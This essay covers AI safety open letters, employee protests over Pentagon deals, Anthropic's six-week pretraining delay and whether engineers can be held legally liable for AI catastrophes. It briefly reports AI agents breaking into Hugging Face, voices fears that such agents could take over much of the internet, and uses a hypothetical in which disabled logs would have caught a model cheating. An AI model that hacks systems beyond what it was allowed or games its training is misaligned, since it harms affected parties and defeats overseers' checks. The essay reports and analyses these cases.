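Google's later conduct has been mixed. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement in which Google dropped its own promise not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, the model DeepMind builds, for any lawful purpose on classified networks. The contract says Gemini shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say this places no enforceable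 obligation on the Pentagon. Musk's company xAI had already accepted similar terms. However, The Next Web reports that Google left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

Nobody has shown that either company helped build a weapon the pledge forbids. But DeepMind, which promised not to support such weapons, now supplies a general-purpose model to a customer whose use of it DeepMind can't see or veto. The pledge didn't address this case, perhaps because people in 2018 still assumed that a weapons project would be recognizable as one.

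Researchers who use AI to design proteins made a more practical promise in March 2024. More than 170 eventually signed a set of commitments, one of which was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A scientist can easily tell whether she is keeping this promise, and keeping it is little burden. Others could check by looking at her invoices, but no one seems to have published such a check.

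### Asking others to stop

The most famous AI letters make appeals rather than commitments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the companies wouldn't. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, most of whom were not training such systems. No frontier developer announced such a pause.

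Musk signed the pause letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI, which released its first chatbot that November. The chatbot was weaker than GPT-4, so he didn't strictly violate the letter's terms, but he was building a competitor while asking the leading lab to wait. Amodei didn't sign, and still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria.

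In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It was so short that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. The statement did a lot to make the subject respectable, but it didn't say who should do what.

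The statement's brevity also made it easy to sign it and then oppose particular rules. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. It may have sincerely believed this, and the statement was too vague to conflict with that position.

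The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the heads of the frontier developers did not. There is still no ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

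### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees can appeal to their own company's leaders, who have to face them at work. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its models, and Anthropic was insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

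The letter began with nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder. It had almost a thousand by the time TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The organisers, who worked for neither company, verified that every signatory was a current employee. That was an improvement on the 2023 pause letter, to which pranksters had added names such as Xi Jinping's. But Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that about half of the first 450 signatories stayed anonymous.

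The letter seemed to work at first, when Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. One legal expert thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee some limits on surveillance.

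In April, more than 580 Google staff signed another letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, and Google confirmed its deal for such work a day later. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) notes that the company reached the agreement while its researchers were protesting. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

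Neither letter committed its signatories to do anything if their leaders said no. The resignations over Maven in 2018 had given managers reason to fear that staff would do more than sign letters, but layoffs had since weakened that threat. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, also told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

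More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, went further by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the government.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI could greatly improve the future but might not. Leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. The statement argues that the world therefore "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone together.

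The statement then asks only that the U.S. government back international work on technical and institutional tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't specify the tools, say when anyone should use them or ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

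The number of signatures rose from 1,134 to 1,224 within about a day, to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and later to 1,386. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the work had to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

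OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees who signed were asking the government for something their employers also wanted, so they took little risk, and the statement was less of a revolt than "We Will Not Be Divided".

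Most employees still didn't sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a first-day count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed, with staff numbers estimated from LinkedIn. Those staff numbers presumably include people in sales and other jobs, so the percentages understate support among researchers. Even so, they are far below the nine in ten OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

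Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement progress but thought it far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording because a call to stop would have lost many signatures.

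If Ruth signs the letter on Tuesday and restarts a failed training run on Wednesday, she hasn't broken her word, because she only asked for a way to slow everyone down. The same is true of Amodei and Pachocki, though they could do far more than Ruth without waiting for the US government to act.

| Document | Signatories | Who has to act | Demand | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
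| Genetic engineering moratorium, July 1974 | 11 scientists | The signatories and other biologists | Defer two types of experiment | Publications, colleagues and NIH grants | Kept until February 1975 |
| Asilomar AI principles, January 2017 | Over 1,000 AI researchers, and others | AI teams and society generally | Follow 23 principles, such as not cutting corners on safety | None | Too vague to judge |
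| Autonomous weapons pledge, July 2018 | Over 2,400 people and 160 organisations | The signatories | Don't take part in or support such weapons | None | No proven breach, but Google and Musk's xAI later accepted loose military terms |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, mostly outside frontier developers | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | It asked for a verifiable pause but didn't say how to verify one | No frontier developer announced such a pause |
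| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Nobody in particular | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | None | More respect for the subject, but no specific action |
| Protein-design commitments, March 2024 | Over 170 scientists | The signatories | Among other things, buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | None in public | Unknown |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 100,000 people | Governments, by implication | Ban superintelligence until it has scientific and public support | None | No ban |
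| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | Their companies' leaders | Refuse mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human oversight | Limited, because the contracts are largely secret | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier developers | The U.S. government | Support an international effort to create tools for pacing AI | None | A voluntary accord and some steps by companies |

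### The statement or the break-ins?

The US government gave the signatories something different from what they had asked for. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

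The request for international work fared worse. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But within days of the accord, Trump had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

It is hard to say how much the statement influenced any of this, because the companies already had other reasons to worry. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face, the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In September, Amodei said he now wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and because he feared that a more capable version of the agents that attacked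 Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

When Amodei set out his plan, he took his title from the statement and linked to it, but he didn't list it as a reason. That is probably a fair measure of its influence. The incidents and the speed of progress gave executives a reason to slow down, while the statement gave them a word for it that sounded less drastic than "pause" and showed that their rivals' senior scientists were worried too. OpenAI would have had to deal with the break-in even if nobody had written the statement, but the statement would probably have attracted less attention and perhaps fewer signatures if the break-in hadn't happened.

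### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to alignment and related projects.

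Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It probably is for Anthropic, but other people benefit only if dangerous AI arrives later or is safer when it comes. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median delay of only two to three days, though the group's forecasters think that is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

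A six-week delay shrinks to a few days largely because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the run may start with a better training recipe in January than it would have in November. Competitors also continue their own work during the delay.

Two or three days is less than one percent of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. But if a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as in the earlier example of Ruth's absence, two and a half days would still prevent about 550,000 expected deaths. The 100 people who changed jobs may matter more than the delay, since a few more days help only if someone uses them to make the model safer.

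Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates depend on a model of events that have never happened, but in both, the wait would achieve more than the postponed training run.

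Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström, who wants the car to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

Unlike "Pacing the Frontier", the 14-day wait is nevertheless a self-binding pledge. Anthropic describes it as an experiment, so it could end the wait without clearly breaking its word. But Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they should be able to tell whether it uses a new model too early. The wait may be the easiest of the AI promises described here for outsiders to check.

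### Do letters lead to action or replace it?

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier" because it "helps establish common knowledge". People have common knowledge of something when they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. This matters to anyone who would act only if others did too. "We Will Not Be Divided" made the same point about the Pentagon, which it accused of playing the companies off against one another: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

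Suppose 200 researchers would each refuse to work on a risky training run if at least 100 colleagues refused too, but each guesses that only 20 would. All 200 keep working, even though they would all prefer to refuse together. A public list of names can correct that guess. "Pacing the Frontier" surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz took it as evidence of more support than he had expected, and Daniel Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities for how the future might go in a more optimistic direction.

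The opposing view is that signing makes people feel they have done their part. Hirschman described officials who doubted the Vietnam War and felt much the same after speaking up. An engineer who has asked the government to act may find it easier to go back to making models more powerful, and her company can cite her signature as evidence that it takes the danger seriously. No one seems to have measured whether signers do more or less about the danger afterwards. Some clearly do more. Dean joined the court brief and Amodei delayed a training run, but both were already unusually powerful and outspoken.

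One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as the 2023 letter about Altman did, and that this one was unlikely to influence the U.S. government. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Trump's response so far mostly supports the first reader's view, though Congress is now considering stronger bills than it was before the summer.

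In the 2023 letter, the signatories also told the board what they might do if it refused. "Pacing the Frontier" showed that more than a thousand people wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would stop work to get it. Researchers could find out by signing a conditional pledge, in which each promises to refuse a specified kind of training run once, say, 200 colleagues have made the same promise. An independent organiser could keep the names secret until then, so nobody would have to take the risk alone. None of the AI letters and pledges in the table works this way.

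## Can an individual engineer be held legally liable for a catastrophe?

After an AI catastrophe, a court could order an engineer to pay for harm she caused or send her to prison, whether or not she had signed a public pledge. Breaking a pledge alone risks little more than her reputation. In practice, injured people usually sue the company, and prosecutors in corporate scandals often find it easier to convict individuals of lying than of carelessness.

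### Suing Ruth

Suppose the families of people who died when the power grids failed sue Ruth for negligence. Under American and English law, they would have to prove that she owed them a duty of care, that she failed to meet it, that her failure caused the deaths, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

People generally have a duty not to injure others physically through carelessness, though a court might hesitate to extend Ruth's duty to the populations of several countries. An American court might apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this formula, someone is negligent if she skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose keeping the logs on would have cost $2 million in computing time, and switching them off raised the chance of a $1 trillion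 disaster by one in 100,000. The expected harm is $10 million, so she should have kept them on. But a court would judge her by what a reasonable engineer in her position would have known, and nobody had told Ruth that a safety team used the logs.

Causation would be even harder to prove. The families would normally have to show that, more likely than not, the deaths wouldn't have happened without her shortcut. The logs would have prevented the disaster only if the safety team had noticed the cheating, managers had believed the team, and the company had fixed the problem before building the next model. If each step had a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all three was 34 percent, so the claim would fail.

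The families would do better to sue Ruth's employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for the wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The families would still need to prove that Ruth or a colleague was negligent, but they could collect from a company with billions of dollars. They could also argue that the company was negligent in letting one engineer switch off a safety team's records.

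In theory Ruth would be liable too. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the firm's name to get the money back. The House of Lords allowed the claim. The ruling was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded in the accident or caused it wilfully.

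California gives employees more formal protection. Its Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. This includes losses from obeying an unlawful order, unless the employee believed at the time that it was unlawful. Directors and senior executives usually have insurance as well. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a shareholders' lawsuit over their oversight of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid.

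An employer can't shield an engineer from a claim if it has no money to pay it. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a surveyor negligently valued a house for a firm whose owner later went bankrupt, leaving no insurance to cover the claim. The English Court of Appeal held the surveyor personally liable to the buyer, even though he was an employee. A catastrophe could also bankrupt a frontier AI developer, but thousands of bereaved families would get almost nothing from suing an individual engineer. Personal claims also make more sense against an engineer who acted deliberately or for her own ends, for instance by selling a copy of a model, because employers and insurers can often refuse to cover her.

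### When carelessness is a crime

Engineers can't insure themselves against prison, but for most serious crimes prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. American criminal codes commonly define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Ruth wasn't conscious of any risk. A research director who had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 percent could hardly claim she was unaware of it, because prosecutors could use her statement as evidence. Her trial would then depend on whether the risk was justified.

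For some offences, American courts can convict executives who neither intended nor took part in the violation. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its warehouses, and he left the problem to subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. Showing that he was powerless to prevent it would have been a defence. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

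Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It applies mainly to laws on food, medicines and pollution, and neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI creates an offence of this kind. Such an offence would suit the division of labour at a frontier developer fairly well, because the executive who could have stopped a training run would face more legal risk than Ruth, who could only have paused it.

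Under English law, people at any level of an organisation can be convicted of gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach caused a death, and that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. The jury must also find the breach bad enough to be criminal. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anaesthetist who hadn't noticed that a patient's oxygen tube had come loose.

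Ruth could probably rely on a later case, *R v Rose* (2017). An optometrist had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and he died five months later from a build-up of fluid in his brain. A proper examination would have revealed the danger. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have found by doing her job properly. Similarly, Ruth would have learned what the logs were for if she had asked. Under Thompson's theory, she would still be to blame if her ignorance was negligent, so English criminal law is more lenient on this point.

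### Whom the authorities have punished

| Person | Accusation | Result | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, structural engineers | Approving a flawed design for the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where walkways fell in 1981 and killed 114 people | Missouri revoked their licences; they faced no criminal charges | Victims won large settlements from companies and insurers |
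| Six scientists and an official in Italy | Falsely reassuring residents before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 | All seven got six years in 2012; an appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 | The official's sentence fell to two years, suspended |
| James Liang, Volkswagen engineer | Helping to design software that cheated in American emissions tests | He pleaded guilty and got 40 months in prison in 2017 | Volkswagen pleaded guilty and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty |
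| Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX | Deceiving the FAA about MCAS | A jury acquitted him in 2022 | Boeing settled with prosecutors and never stood trial |
| Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief | Hiding a 2016 data breach from federal regulators | A jury convicted him in 2022; he got three years' probation | Uber admitted the cover-up and avoided prosecution |
| Rafaela Vasquez, backup driver in an Uber self-driving car | Not watching the road when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation | Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber |

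Liang, Forkner and Sullivan all faced charges of deceiving the government. Prosecutors can often prove a lie with a few documents, without having to show how the work of hundreds of people led to a death. An AI evaluator who knowingly sends a regulator a false safety report may therefore be in more legal danger than an engineer whose honest mistake does far more harm.

Even deception can be hard to prove against one person. Forkner had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He later discovered that the software worked at much lower speeds than he had thought, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Prosecutors accused him of then withholding this discovery from the FAA. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him within hours.

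The defendants in the L'Aquila trial were charged with reassuring people without good grounds before an earthquake, though many people remember the trial as a prosecution of scientists for failing to predict it. After months of small tremors, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said on television that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, an idea seismologists reject. Relatives testified that some of the victims would otherwise have slept outdoors. The appeal court decided that the scientists weren't to blame for what De Bernardinis had said. An AI researcher who told the public, without evidence, that a dangerous model was safe would be in a position more like De Bernardinis's than the scientists'.

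The Hyatt engineers were answerable because they were licensed. Two of the hotel's walkways hung one above the other. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods attached to the ceiling, so the upper walkway's beams had to support only their own floor. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper connections, which eventually gave way. The engineers and the fabricator disagreed about who should have checked the connections, but the drawings carried Gillum's seal, which has no equivalent in frontier AI.

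### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so pilots who had been monitoring the plane suddenly had to fly it.

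Vasquez's case fits Elish's description closely. The Uber car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Vasquez should have been watching the road, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine work for hours and take over within seconds, which people do badly. Federal investigators criticised both her inattention and Uber's safety culture, but only Vasquez was criminally charged.

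The idea fits the other cases less well. Liang knowingly worked on the cheating software, Sullivan was a senior executive, and Gillum's job was to answer for his firm's designs. The better complaint is that people above or beside them escaped punishment. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States, and his trial in Germany stopped in 2024 because of his health. German judges did convict four other former Volkswagen managers and engineers in 2025. When Sullivan's judge sentenced him, he asked why Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wasn't facing charges too.

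Liability seems to fall mainly on people who leave clear evidence, and only sometimes on those who make the big decisions. An executive who sets an impossible deadline can cause an engineer to take a shortcut, but setting the deadline is not a crime, and the engineer leaves a record of the shortcut. After the grids failed, investigators could within minutes find Ruth's name beside the change to the logging software, while her manager might have mentioned the deadline only in conversation.

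### What AI laws say

As of December 2026, the main American laws on frontier AI penalise companies. California's SB 53 requires "frontier developers", not their staff, to report serious incidents and forbids them from making false statements about catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue for a year.

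New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the earlier limits were $10 million and $30 million.

The RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives victims no new right to sue, but they could still bring a negligence claim because it leaves other law intact. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A company would probably use this to blame a hacker or a customer. It could also try to blame Ruth, but under vicarious liability that wouldn't help much unless she had acted outside her job.

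Some officials have proposed going further. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026). By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), as introduced, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

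Tennessee considered a bill that explicitly covered individuals as well as companies. LegiList's *HB 1455* (2026) describes a version that would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or support homicide. The same penalty would have applied to training AI to give emotional support. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) warned that this would criminalise ordinary features of nearly every major chatbot. Legislators had replaced the felony with an order to study AI by the time the Senate version became law in May, as FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026) shows.

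The harshest proposal for frontier AI workers is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or try to, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

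Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* reads the prison term as applying to "the individuals in charge", but the sponsors' summary says only "persons", which could include Ruth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors say that today's models can already do this. If they are right, many engineers could be breaking the law as soon as it took effect, and prosecutors would have to choose which ones to charge.

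Several AI company employees endorsed the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. An engineer could reasonably support it because if she quits today, she can expect someone else to take her job, but under a criminal ban her replacement would risk prison too.

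### Would personal liability make engineers more careful?

A company can treat a fine as a business expense, and its shareholders bear most of the cost, whereas a prison sentence punishes the person who broke the law. The threat of prison would also help Ruth refuse her manager, because "I could go to prison for this" is harder to dismiss than a clause in a code of ethics.

If the law punishes people only after a disaster, the threat is weak when the disaster is unlikely. Suppose Ruth, an engineer, has $2 million and takes a shortcut that raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. Even if a court would certainly take everything she has, the shortcut adds only $200 to her expected loss, which is probably less than her bonus for meeting the deadline. If she would also certainly get a 20-year sentence, it adds about 17.5 hours to her expected time in prison. People don't really make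 decisions this way, but the calculation shows how little an unlikely punishment can matter compared with a deadline.

Fear of punishment can also make people hide mistakes. In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had made serious errors, but she had also been covering for absent colleagues while a computer failure delayed test results. Many British doctors later said they would write less frankly about their own mistakes, although prosecutors hadn't used her written reflections at her trial. At a frontier developer, fear of prosecution could stop engineers from putting doubts in writing, which would leave investigators and worried colleagues with less evidence.

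Lawmakers can reduce this danger by treating people who confess more leniently than people who conceal. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the violation was a crime or involved an accident. Whistleblower laws don't generally excuse whistleblowers' own offences, but a rule like the one for pilots would give Ruth a good reason to tell someone about the missing logs as soon as she learned what they were for, well before the next model was ready.

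Since extinction would leave no court to try anyone, laws that punish only the outcome can't deter it. But legislators can make dangerous conduct a crime even if no one gets hurt, as they have with drunk driving. If switching off required safety records carried a one-year sentence and inspectors caught one offender in ten, Ruth's expected punishment would be about 36 days instead of 17 and a half hours.

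Such a law would still tend to catch Ruth before her manager, unless legislators wrote it to target managers. Britain tried to do this for banks after the financial crisis. Since 2016, senior managers there have faced up to seven years in prison for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if they knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below the expected standard. Nobody appears to have been convicted of this offence.

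## Is individual conscience a safeguard or a distraction from institutional responsibility?

Britain's offence for bankers at least holds the people who run the bank responsible. Most appeals to conscience in AI place the responsibility on people like Ruth, who are expected to refuse, resign or speak up while their employers carry on. Critics think this is backwards, and would focus more on what the law lets Ruth's company do than on her character.

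### The case that it is a distraction

Suppose everyone at one frontier developer is conscientious, and they persuade it to spend an extra year on safety. Customers and investors move to a rival, and a year later the best model comes from a company whose staff had fewer doubts. If competition works like this, it determines what companies build, regardless of who works for them. Governments reason similarly about one another. Axios quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026 that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

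Jacob Coxon's complaint was also mainly about the race, as the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said in an interview broadcast by TPT, a public television station. If the race is the problem, replacing Anthropic's staff with better people wouldn't help.

Appeals to conscience also shift the burden of safety from shareholders to employees. If a law makes developers keep safety records, shareholders bear the cost. If the public relies on Ruth to refuse to switch the records off, she may lose her job. In many industries an inspector would check the records, but American AI companies more or less police themselves, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a September 2026 CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman.

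Some evidence suggests that small individual remedies can weaken support for large collective ones. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that fewer people supported a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out, apparently because the nudge offered hope of a painless solution. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax.

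The AI debate hasn't obviously gone the same way. AI workers who have gotten the public's attention have mostly used it to ask for rules. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to act.

A more awkward charge is that principled staff make their employers look trustworthy. After Evan Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, he added in a second post that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its risk report but judged present AI unlikely to gain such power. Gold and colleagues report that when CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that post. There is no reason to doubt Hubinger's sincerity, but his reassurance was more persuasive than a press officer's would have been because he had just said the company had no plan. Ramkumar reports that Coxon himself had moved to Anthropic because of its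 reputation for safety.

A company can lobby against the rules its staff want. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. But a developer without any worried staff would probably lobby just as hard and do less safety research. Still, principled staff lend their company credibility, which is a real drawback of their working there and a reason for them to say publicly when they disagree with its lobbying.

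### The case that it is a safeguard

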